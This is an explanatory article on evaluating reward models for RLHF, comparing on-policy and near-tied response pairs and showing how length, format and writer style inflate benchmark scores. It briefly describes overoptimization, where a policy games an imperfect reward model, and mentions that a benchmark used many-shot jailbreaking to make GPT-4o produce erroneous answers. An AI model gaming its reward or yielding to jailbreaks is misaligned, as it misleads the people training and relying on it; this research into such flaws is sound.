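# On-policy and near-tied comparison pairs in reward-model evaluation

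## What does a reward-model evaluation set measure, and what are on-policy and near-tied pairs?

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train a large language model, or to choose among its outputs, when asking a person to judge every response would take too long. The language model being trained or sampled from is called the policy. Reward models became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train the first version of ChatGPT.

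Researchers usually test a reward model on an evaluation set, which is a fixed collection of prompts, each with two or more responses that people or a checking program have already ranked by quality. The score is the share of prompts for which the reward model ranks the best response first. That score depends heavily on which responses are in the set. Some researchers hold that the responses should come from the policy that the reward model will later be used to train. Others hold that the responses should differ only slightly in quality, so that the reward model cannot score well by spotting obvious gaps.

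### How a reward model turns comparisons into scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the result.

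The preference data consist of comparison pairs. Each pair holds a prompt and two responses, one labelled better (chosen) and one labelled worse (rejected). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a component that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$, a rejected response $y_r$ and a score function $r$, it gives the probability that a person prefers $y_c$:

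$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula, which uses only the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 1 means the higher-scoring response is chosen with a probability of about 0.73, and a difference of 3 raises that to about 0.95. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself and can't be compared with a 4 from another reward model.

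### Best-of-N selection and policy-gradient training

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. For each prompt, the policy produces $N$ responses, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_j \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} r(x, y_j)$$

The policy itself stays as it was. Only the identity of the top response matters, and the distance to the runner-up has no effect.

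Policy-gradient training changes the policy. It is a family of reinforcement-learning methods, among them PPO, RLOO and GRPO, that share one loop: sample responses from the policy, score them, adjust the policy's weights so that higher-scored responses become more likely, and repeat. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

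where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model (typically the policy before this training), and the KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart. A larger $\tau$ keeps them closer. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. A policy that drifts far enough can find responses that score highly without being good, and past some point a rising score no longer brings better responses, or brings worse ones. Researchers call this overoptimization.

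### Why teams want a test before the run

A reward model ultimately matters for the quality of the language model trained with it. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) accept a full training run as the gold standard but call it "prohibitively expensive". In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that running their evaluation set on a reward model with 8 billion parameters took about 8 minutes, while each PPO training run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. They trained around 120 reward models of that size but ran PPO with only 17. Running it with all 120 would have taken about 92,000 GPU-hours, compared with 55,000 for the entire project.

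*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) points out a difficulty besides expense. When a finished policy behaves badly, the developer cannot tell from the policy whether the reward model or the optimization was at fault. Testing the reward model directly evaluates it separately from the optimization.

An evaluation set is useful to the extent that it has predictive validity, meaning that its score predicts the quality of the policy a developer would get by using the reward model. Measuring predictive validity requires optimizing policies with the reward models, which takes more compute than running the evaluation set but only has to be done once. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) scores a group of reward models on its benchmark, applies each one to the same starting policy (once with best-of-N selection and once with PPO), ranks the reward models by the resulting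 policies, and computes how well this ranking correlates with the benchmark's. Since the true quality of a response can't be observed directly, many such experiments use a separate reward model as a substitute for human preferences. Wen and colleagues do this, and define policy regret as the true reward a developer loses by optimizing against the reward model instead of the true reward.

### Ranking accuracy, with one item worked through

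The standard score on an evaluation set is ranking accuracy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, define it for items with one chosen response $y^+$ and $K$ rejected responses $y^-_1, \dots, y^-_K$. For a set $\mathcal{S}$ of such items,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(r;\mathcal{S}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-_1,\dots,y^-_K)\in\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_{k} r(x,y^-_k) < r(x,y^+)\Big]$$

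The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. When $K = 1$, the item is an ordinary comparison pair, and random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Most items in RewardBench 2 have three rejected responses, so random guessing gives 25 percent accuracy on those items.

Take an invented item with the prompt "Why does the Moon show phases?" and these scores:

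| Response | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that we see a changing share of the Moon's sunlit half, over a cycle of 29.5 days | chosen | 2.1 |
| Says that the Earth's shadow causes the phases | rejected | 0.4 |
| Gives the right explanation but puts the cycle at 27.3 days | rejected | 1.9 |
| Gives the right explanation at greater length and adds that the far side never gets sunlight | rejected | 2.3 |

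The highest rejected score is 2.3, which exceeds 2.1, so the item counts as 0. Split into three separate pairs, the same scores would have earned two successes out of three. *RMGAP* (2026) notes this strictness: a single ranking error fails the whole item. (Its name for the measure is "best-of-N accuracy", which should not be confused with best-of-N selection.)

The formula also ignores the size of each gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the three differences, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.2, correspond to probabilities of about 0.85, 0.55 and 0.45 that a person prefers the chosen response. The second comparison is much closer to even than the first, but accuracy counts both as equal successes. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example, in which a reward model scored two descriptions of Schrödinger's cat that differed in one word. The correct description, with "superposition", scored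 4.48, and the wrong one, with "entanglement", scored 4.47, so the pair counts as a success. A longer version of the wrong description scored 4.66, so pairing it with the correct one gives a failure.

A reward model's ranking accuracy therefore depends on the responses being ranked. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested one reward model on two kinds of pair for the same prompts. The model ranked 76.2 percent of pairs correctly when the responses came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and 58.7 percent when they came from the policy about to be trained.

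### Source and closeness are separate properties

Four terms describe the pairs in an evaluation set, three for where the responses come from and one for how far apart they are.

- In an **on-policy pair**, both responses come from the policy that the developer intends to train.
- In an **off-policy pair**, at least one response comes from another model or from a human writer.
- In a **same-model pair**, one model wrote both responses, whether or not that model is the policy.
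- In a **near-tied pair**, the responses differ little in quality: one is only slightly better, or has one small error.

In a near-tied pair, one response is still better, whereas in a true tie the two are equally good. For example, "red" and "green" are equally good replies to a request for a colour of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues use this example in a part of their benchmark devoted to such questions, where they check that every correct answer outscores every incorrect one and that the reward model does not score the correct answers too far apart.

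It is easy to assume that on-policy pairs are close and that pairs from two models are far apart. Neither has to be so, as the Moon prompt shows:

| | Lopsided | Near-tied |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** (both from the policy) | One sample explains the phases correctly. Another blames the Earth's shadow. | Both samples explain the phases correctly. One gives the cycle as 27.3 days. |
| **Off-policy** (from two other models) | A large model explains the phases correctly. A small one repeats the question. | Two models of similar strength explain the phases correctly. One gives the cycle as 27.3 days. |

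Lopsided on-policy pairs arise because sampling is random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. For half of their benchmark, Frick and colleagues drew 32 responses per prompt from a single model and kept the prompts that had both correct and incorrect responses. How much the attempts vary depends on the model. Malik and colleagues chose a weaker model to write the responses for their best-of-N experiments because stronger models got so many of their 16 attempts right that the reward models had little to choose between.

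Pairs from two models can also be close, because many models are now about equally good. The other half of the benchmark by Frick and colleagues consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous responses from two models. Users can declare a tie, and the researchers had to exclude those votes when computing accuracy.

Pairs in which the same model wrote both responses are easily mistaken for on-policy pairs. In most of RM-Bench, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both the chosen and the rejected response. These pairs are on-policy for a team that trains GPT-4o but off-policy for everyone else, however similar the two responses look.

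Strictly, an on-policy response comes from the current policy, which changes throughout policy-gradient training. An evaluation set assembled before training can only contain responses from the initial policy. Razin and colleagues used these responses for their on-policy measurement.

### Three meanings of "on-policy"

Reward-model researchers use "on-policy" to mean three different things. In the first sense, defined above, the evaluation responses come from the policy. This sense describes the test, and it is the only one of the three directly relevant to choosing comparison pairs.

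Malik and colleagues use "on-policy" in a second sense, for a reward model built from the same line of models as the policy. They report that this match affects PPO results. Their policy belonged to the Tulu family from the Allen Institute for AI, so they counted reward models built on Tulu as on-policy and those built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as off-policy. They used the same evaluation set for both.

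The third meaning concerns the pairs that developers use to train the reward model. In one experiment, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) trained one reward model on pairs of responses written by the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and another on pairs written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It calls the first set of responses on-policy and the second off-policy. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) keeps updating the reward model during reinforcement learning, using responses that the policy has just produced.

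These meanings can conflict. In *Chasing the Tail*, the policy was a Qwen model, but both reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The reward model trained on the policy's own responses is therefore on-policy if the term refers to its training data, but off-policy if it refers to the model it started from.

The experiment by Razin and colleagues separates the three. All the reward models they trained started from the same model as the policy, so ancestry was constant. They varied the share of training prompts with pairs from the policy in five steps from 0 to 100 percent, and measured each reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses and on UltraFeedback's. The reward model with no on-policy training data had the highest accuracy of the five on UltraFeedback (76.2 percent) and the lowest on the policy's responses (58.7 percent). The one trained entirely on the policy's responses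 had the lowest accuracy on UltraFeedback (63.0 percent) and the highest on the policy's responses (66.0 percent), so a developer choosing the most accurate model would have picked a different one of these two depending on the test.

### The two claims

The first of two arguments for changing how evaluation sets are built is that easy pairs inflate scores. Liu and colleagues argue that benchmark builders often save money by taking the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, and that a reward model can then do well by recognizing the strong model's style. Their criticism covers the original *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has one chosen and one rejected response for each prompt.

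The other claim is that subtle or on-policy pairs predict training results better. Liu and colleagues make this claim for subtle pairs. The argument for on-policy pairs is that the reward model scores only the policy's own responses during reinforcement learning, so accuracy on responses very different from the policy's may mislead, as Razin and colleagues warn. Wen and colleagues asked experimentally whether accuracy correlates more strongly with policy regret when every test response comes from the model to be optimized. Because a pair's source and closeness vary independently, the claim needs separate evidence for subtle pairs and for on-policy pairs.

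The claim about inflation can also be true while the claim about prediction is false. Suppose three reward models score 96, 93 and 90 percent on an easy set and 74, 68 and 61 percent on a hard one. The easy set inflates all three scores, but both sets rank the models in the same order, so a developer who picks the top scorer would choose the same model using either set.

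## How do obvious gaps between responses inflate scores?

Lambert and colleagues released the original RewardBench in 2024. By March 2025, the best reward models ranked at least 95 percent of its pairs correctly, according to *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga et al., 2025). These scores probably overstate the models' ability. In many pairs, the better response also differs from the other in length, layout and author, so a model can use any of these differences to pick it without judging quality.

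### Where the original pairs came from

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four main sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. For most of the Chat section, Lambert and colleagues paired a strong model's response with a weak model's. They chose the models by their win rates on AlpacaEval, a public test of how often a model's responses beat a reference model's. Other pairs came from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions for which GPT-4 had rated many models' responses from 1 to 10.

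| Subset | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo (win rate 97.7%) | Alpaca 7B (26.5%) |
| AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B (92.7%) | Guanaco 13B (52.6%) |
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tulu 2 DPO 70B (95.0%) | Davinci003 (50.0%) |
| MT-Bench Easy | 28 | rating of 10 | rating of 1 |
| MT-Bench Medium | 40 | rating of 9 | rating of 2 to 5 |
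| MT-Bench Hard (in Chat Hard) | 37 | rating of 7 or 8 | rating of 5 or 6 |

Some of these gaps are very large. Lambert and colleagues checked the MT-Bench pairs by hand and found that the lowest-rated responses were often gibberish or repetitive text.

In each of the 447 math pairs, the chosen response is a person's reference solution and the rejected one is a wrong solution from a version of GPT-4. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that the human solutions averaged 218.9 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 407.1 for machine-generated ones. People often leave out steps they work out in their heads, while models tend to write out every step.

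Some parts of the benchmark have less obvious gaps. In the 984 code pairs, the correct and the faulty program often differ by only one or two tokens. Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a dataset of trick pairs in which the rejected response reads well but answers a slightly different request.

### Scoring well without judging content

A shortcut of this kind usually starts in the training data. If people mostly chose longer or more tidily formatted responses, Bradley-Terry training raises the scores of such responses, because that makes the recorded choices more probable. The reward model then gives a bonus for the trait whether or not the content is good. If the chosen responses in an evaluation set have the same trait, the bonus also helps the model score them above the rejected ones.

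To see the effect on accuracy, split the difference between the two scores into a part $\Delta$ that depends on content and a bonus $b$ that the chosen response gets for its appearance:

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \Delta + b$$

A reward model ranks the pair correctly whenever $\Delta > -b$, where $\Delta$ is the correct response's lead on content and $b$ is the bonus added to its score. With a bonus of 2, the model can score the wrong response 1.5 points higher on content and still rank the pair correctly.

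Wu and colleagues noticed that in RewardBench's math pairs, every chosen solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while every rejected solution puts it under the heading "# Answer". A program that only checked for the box would score 100 percent. When they swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, ranking accuracy fell from over 95 percent to as low as 73 percent.

After the swap, the bonus counts against the chosen response, so the reward model succeeds only when $\Delta > b$. If format acts as a simple bonus, the 22-point gap between the two results is the share of pairs on which format decided the outcome, meaning that the reward model was right when the box was on the correct solution and wrong when it wasn't.

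Reward models tend to favour long responses, so Lambert and colleagues aimed for chosen responses that were similar in length to the rejected ones or shorter. In the math pairs, a bias towards long responses therefore lowers a reward model's score, and a bias towards short ones raises it. The AlpacaEval Length subset removes most of the length cue, since responses from the two models that wrote them average 1,790 and 1,774 characters. One older reward model, OpenAssistant's reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2, ranked 99.0 percent of AlpacaEval Easy and 96.8 percent of AlpacaEval Hard correctly, but only 41.1 percent of AlpacaEval Length. The win rates of the two models that wrote the responses are about 45 points apart in the Hard subset and 40 points apart in the Length subset, so a smaller gap in quality can hardly explain the drop. Dependence on length is the likelier cause, though the subsets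 also use different models. More than ten other reward models scored above 90 percent on the length-matched pairs, so they did not need the length cue.

The identity of the writer can also inflate scores. In AlpacaEval Easy, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every chosen response and Alpaca 7B every rejected one, so a reward model that favors GPT-4 Turbo's style can get all 100 pairs right. LLMBar's trick pairs largely remove this advantage. Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9 percent on the Chat section, but only 31.3 percent on LLMBar pairs whose rejected response answers a closely related request from the same dataset, and 39.1 percent on pairs whose rejected response answers a similar request that GPT-4 made up. It scored 76.6 percent on pairs where GPT-4 had been told to write an unhelpful response. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so a score of 31.3 percent means that some feature other than correctness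 regularly led the model to prefer the wrong response.

A strong model's style is evidence of quality when the other response comes from a weak model, but it doesn't help in best-of-N selection, because the same policy writes all the candidates.

### Accuracy by the size of the gap

Close pairs would be harder even for a reward model that used no shortcuts, because a small error is enough to reverse their ranking. Suppose the error in the difference between two scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The model would then rank 69 percent of pairs correctly when the true difference is 0.5, 84 percent when it is 1, and 98 percent when it is 2.

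*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tests this idea by changing only the gaps between scores. It compares a model that learns from the original true scores with one that learns from evenly spaced scores in the same order. For $m$ responses, even spacing puts neighbours $2/m$ apart, the largest minimum gap possible on a scale of that width. The evenly spaced scores gave substantially higher accuracy, especially when training data were scarce. The improvement was greatest on the pairs with the smallest original gaps, the bottom 10 and 30 percent.

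The same pattern appears when people judge the gap between responses. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models of that name, sorts test pairs by how strongly annotators preferred one response, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta's two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, were most accurate on pairs with a clear winner, and their accuracy fell gradually as the responses became more alike.

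The MT-Bench pairs give a rough measure of this inflation. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, one of the top open reward models of 2024, ranked every Easy and Medium pair correctly but only 29 of the 37 Hard pairs (78.4 percent). With so few Hard pairs, each one changes the score by 2.7 percentage points. The Hard labels are also less certain. Lambert and colleagues wrote that these pairs mostly differed in style, such as a short answer against a long one, and that the team kept GPT-4's ranking as long as there was some reason for it. Some of the model's eight errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the labels.

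### The mix of pairs sets the headline score

If a share $e$ of an evaluation set consists of easy pairs, the overall accuracy is

$$A = e\,a_{\text{easy}} + (1-e)\,a_{\text{hard}}$$

where $a_{\text{easy}}$ and $a_{\text{hard}}$ are the reward model's accuracies on the two kinds. FsfairX scored 99.4 percent on Chat and 65.1 percent on Chat Hard. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which led the leaderboard that Lambert and colleagues published, scored 96.9 and 76.8 percent. Different mixes of the two sections would have given these results:

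| Share of Chat pairs | ArmoRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 86.9% | 82.3% |
| 10% | 78.8% | 68.5% |

FsfairX can score anywhere from 68.5 to 96.0 percent, with no change to the model, depending on the share of easy Chat pairs in the set. The ranking also changes, with ArmoRM leading until Chat pairs make up about 82 percent of the set and FsfairX leading after that. When a set has enough easy pairs, a small difference on them can outweigh a large one on hard pairs. FsfairX's lead on Chat is 2.5 points, or about nine pairs out of 358.

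Benchmark builders have to choose a mix of pairs, and they do this partly through weighting. RewardBench averages its section scores, so the 358 Chat pairs together count as much as the 1,431 Reasoning pairs.

### The 20-point drop on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Most of the new items have three rejected responses, so random guessing gives 25 percent instead of 50, and the drop can't be read simply as the amount by which easy pairs had inflated the old scores. Malik and colleagues wanted the lower baseline because it leaves more room for improvement.

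If the three comparisons in an item were independent, a reward model that ranks 90 percent of pairs correctly would get about 73 percent of items right ($0.9^3 = 0.729$). The change of format alone would lower its score by 17 points.

The comparisons are unlikely to be independent, because all three involve the same chosen response. A reward model that scores this response too low may lose to all three rejected ones at once, and it fails one item where independent errors might have spoiled three. With 90 percent accuracy on each comparison, item accuracy can be as low as 70 percent, if errors never coincide, or as high as 90 percent, if they always do. A plausible middle case gives every response's score its own normally distributed error and makes the three rejected responses equally good:

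| Accuracy on pairs | Item accuracy, independent comparisons | Item accuracy, shared chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 88% |
| 90% | 73% | 78% |
| 80% | 51% | 61% |

For a reward model that scores 90 percent, the format accounts for 12 to 17 points, which is most of the 20-point drop. For one that scores 95 percent, as the leading models did, it accounts for only 7 to 9 points.

Results within RewardBench 2 also suggest that accuracy depends on the content of the items. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in Malik and colleagues' published results, scored 98.4 percent on items where the rejected responses stray from the request. It scored 66.3 percent on items with a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". Both parts use one chosen and three rejected responses. Taking cube roots to convert the scores to pair accuracies gives about 99.5 and 87 percent, so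 the items with precise instructions remain much harder.

Several other things changed between the two benchmarks. About 70 percent of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions from real users, some subject areas are new, and the section on true ties has its own scoring rule. Splitting each four-response item into three pairs and measuring accuracy on those pairs would allow a fairer comparison with the old accuracy.

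### Overfitting as a rival explanation

Developers may also have fitted their reward models to RewardBench, which had been public for over a year. Lambert and colleagues themselves warned that some models might have trained on its AlpacaEval or MT-Bench data. Wu and colleagues looked for overfitting by altering RewardBench's pairs in 28 ways that should leave the correct ranking unchanged. They put quotation marks around the text, added spaces around punctuation, introduced typing errors and had Llama 3 70B paraphrase the prompt and both responses. Some changes were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one.

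In tests of ten of the top models on RewardBench, accuracy fell substantially across models and types of change, in many cases to below 50 percent. The most accurate of the seven models that output a numerical score lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. These results fit the overfitting explanation and make it hard to take a score of 95 percent at face value.

However, they do not establish overfitting to RewardBench in particular. Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated conversations. Its accuracy fell from 93.6 to 78.3 percent on Chat and from 86.6 to 65.9 percent on Reasoning. Nobody had tuned this model for the leaderboard, so general sensitivity to wording can produce large drops without any fitting to the benchmark. The misleading changes also make the average look worse than it would in ordinary use. Paraphrasing alone lowered the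 model's accuracy by 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the section.

A second reward model from the same experiment gives stronger evidence that the original scores can mislead. Wu and colleagues trained it to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. It scored lower than the standard model on all four sections of the original RewardBench, but higher on three of them after the changes. The researchers then used each model to pick the best of 64 responses, and also trained a policy on the responses it picked. In both tests, the outputs obtained with the paraphrase-trained model won more often, in up to 59 percent of comparisons. The judge was Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases used in training, so a test with human judges would be more convincing.

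### Scores in 2026

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, tested seven public judges with about 7 billion parameters each, which makes it possible to check the format explanation on individual models. These judges are generative reward models, which read the responses together and write a verdict instead of giving each one a number. The table shows their accuracy on math. The third column is the RewardBench score cubed, which is the accuracy we would expect from the four-response format alone if the three comparisons were independent.

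| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench, cubed | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 98.0% | 54.6% | 59.8% |
| RM-NLHF-Qwen-7B | 92.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| RM-R1-DS-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 90.6% | 74.4% | 67.8% | 84.1% |
| CompassJudger-2-7B-Instruct | 85.7% | 62.9% | 44.3% | 62.4% |
| RRM-7B | 83.7% | 58.6% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B | 81.2% | 53.6% | 55.7% | 63.3% |
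| JudgeLRM-7B | 64.4% | 26.7% | 44.3% | 60.5% |

On average, the seven judges fall from 85.3 percent on RewardBench to 57.6 percent on RewardBench 2. Cubing the old scores predicts 64.6 percent, so the format could account for about 21 of the 28 points. Three judges beat their cubed scores, as one would expect if their errors tend to coincide. But RISE-Judge got 444 of the 447 old math pairs right, which predicts 98 percent on the new items, and scored only 54.6 percent.

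The number of rejected responses does not explain RISE-Judge's drop of almost 40 points on RM-Bench, because RM-Bench, like RewardBench, bases its score on comparing two responses at a time. The scores are compatible with the judge depending on the box around the correct answer or having trained on material close to RewardBench. Of the seven judges, the one with the highest math score on RewardBench has the lowest on RM-Bench.

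## How are subtle-difference pairs made, and can their labels be trusted?

Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench, the 2024 benchmark on which RISE-Judge lost almost 40 points, so that a reward model would have to use the responses' content to rank a pair. For math and code, they sampled one model repeatedly and paired a right answer with a wrong one. For general questions, they inserted an error into a good response. They then rewrote the responses in several styles to compare plain correct answers with polished wrong ones. These methods remove many of the cues that inflate scores on RewardBench. However, pairs with smaller differences are also harder to label correctly.

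### Sampling one model until it succeeds and fails

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write several solutions to each math and coding problem, checked them against known answers or with test programs, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. They dropped every problem that GPT-4o always solved or always failed. 228 of the 984 coding problems remained.

For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used the same method to make 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on coding. They took both answers in each pair from the same model, partly to avoid the gaps in skill and style that inflate RewardBench scores, and partly because language models used as judges tend to favour their own writing. Malik and colleagues later found a similar but slight preference in reward models, which ranked responses from the model they were built on higher than other reward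 models did. When both responses come from the same model, any such preference helps them equally.

Tan and colleagues expected a model to have trouble ranking its own right and wrong answers, because it could not reliably solve those problems. To check, they made 270 more pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3 percent on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8 percent on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6 percent on its own pairs and 53.9 percent on Claude's, so Claude's pairs seem to be harder in general. If judging their own answers lowers both models' accuracy equally, these figures imply that it lowers accuracy by about 8 points, and that Claude's pairs are about 11 points harder for any judge. A set of pairs written by one model may therefore be unfair to reward models built on that model.

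The judges' scores look worse than they are. Tan and colleagues showed each pair to a judge twice, once in each order, and gave no credit if the two verdicts contradicted each other, so a judge guessing at random would score 25 percent. A reward model scores each response separately, so the order doesn't matter and random guessing gives 50 percent. The best reward model they tested, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, matched Claude's 64.3 percent, but with the higher baseline. Four of the five reward models scored exactly 50 percent on the coding pairs.

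Repeated sampling doesn't guarantee near-tied pairs, but it does even out response length. In RM-Bench, the correct and incorrect math solutions both average 720 tokens in their original form.

The checking program can also produce wrong labels. Tan and colleagues found that it sometimes rejected correct solutions over minor formatting problems. A pair built from such a solution is actually a tie, and a judge can match its label by noticing the format. To catch these errors, Tan and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, check every solution regardless of format and removed those on which it disagreed with the program. Lucky guesses are harder to catch. The knowledge questions are multiple choice, so a response can reach the right option through bad reasoning and still count as the better one.

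### Inserting an error

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Liu and colleagues made the wrong responses themselves. They had GPT-4o answer 519 factual prompts from AlpacaEval. They then used many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of a model doing something it would normally avoid, to get versions of these answers with factual errors. Human annotators checked that each original answer was accurate and that the altered version contained an error. Of the 519 prompts, 183 passed this check according to the paper's text, but 129 according to its table of statistics.

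This method can produce extremely close pairs. The two responses in the Schrödinger's cat pair, for example, differ by one word and score 4.48 and 4.47. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that difference implies a 50.2 percent chance that a person prefers the correct one.

Inserting errors can also change a response's length. In the detailed chat responses, the versions with errors average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351. A reward model that gives longer responses higher scores is therefore at a disadvantage on these pairs, even when both responses are in the same style.

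### The safety pairs

RM-Bench has 441 safety items. In 157 of them, the prompt sounds alarming but is harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. GPT-4o wrote both responses, a helpful one and a refusal it gave when told to be overcautious. In the other 284, the prompt is harmful and the better response is GPT-4o's refusal. The worse response comes from a version of Llama 3.1 8B without the usual safety restrictions. These 284 pairs make up about a fifth of the benchmark, and a reward model could rank them by the difference in style between the two models.

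Safety is also by far the easiest subject. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in Liu and colleagues' results, scored 95.7 percent on safety, 69.5 on chat, 60.6 on math and 54.5 on code. The use of a second model can't fully explain this gap. Even if the reward model ranked all 284 two-model items correctly, it would need about 88 percent on the 157 items written entirely by GPT-4o to reach its overall safety score. More likely, refusals are easy to tell from answers, and harmful content is easy to spot. These pairs are useful for testing safety preferences, but few are near-tied.

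### Nine comparisons from each pair

GPT-4o's responses are usually long and formatted with Markdown (headings, bold text and lists). Liu and colleagues had it remove the formatting to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarize that to make a concise one. With three versions of each response, every pair gives nine comparisons:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
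|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Chosen: detailed with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

The correct response has the richer style in easy comparisons, and the wrong response has it in hard ones. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0 percent on easy comparisons, 74.7 percent on normal ones and 46.6 percent on hard ones. On hard comparisons, it scored only 28.4 percent in math and 30.7 percent in code, well below random guessing.

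If style acts as a simple bonus, these figures imply that it decided about 42 percent of comparisons. In 14.3 percent (89.0 minus 74.7), the reward model scored the wrong response higher on content, but the correct one won when it had the richer style. In another 28.1 percent (74.7 minus 46.6), the correct response scored higher on content but lost when the wrong one had the richer style.

The labels "easy" and "hard" are based on the assumption that the reward model favors long, formatted text. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct has the opposite bias, scoring 57.5 percent on the easy comparisons and 69.4 percent on the hard ones. A low hard score therefore shows a bias towards long, formatted text, while a low easy score can show a bias against it.

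The hard comparisons also depend on a rule about what counts as better. Tan and colleagues state that a response should first follow the instruction, then be correct, and only then have a pleasing style. Concise chat responses in RM-Bench average 40 tokens, while wrong responses with Markdown average 489. Some users might prefer the long response despite one small error, and for them the label would be wrong. Summarizing can also remove the sentence that contained the error, which would make the two concise responses equally good.

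### Scores since 2024

Reward models have improved greatly on these comparisons. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had checked. They also trained one of the models on pairs they had first discarded, after swapping the chosen and rejected responses. The table compares three of these eight models with the 2024 leader and with a Gemma 2 9B model that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained on an older Skywork dataset.

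| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |
| The same, with swapped pairs added (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, older Skywork data (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |

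The last row shows that the bias towards style persists in a 2026 reward model trained on data from 2024, so better data probably explain most of the improvement. Size also matters, since the 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained on the same improved data but scored only 54.8 percent on hard comparisons.

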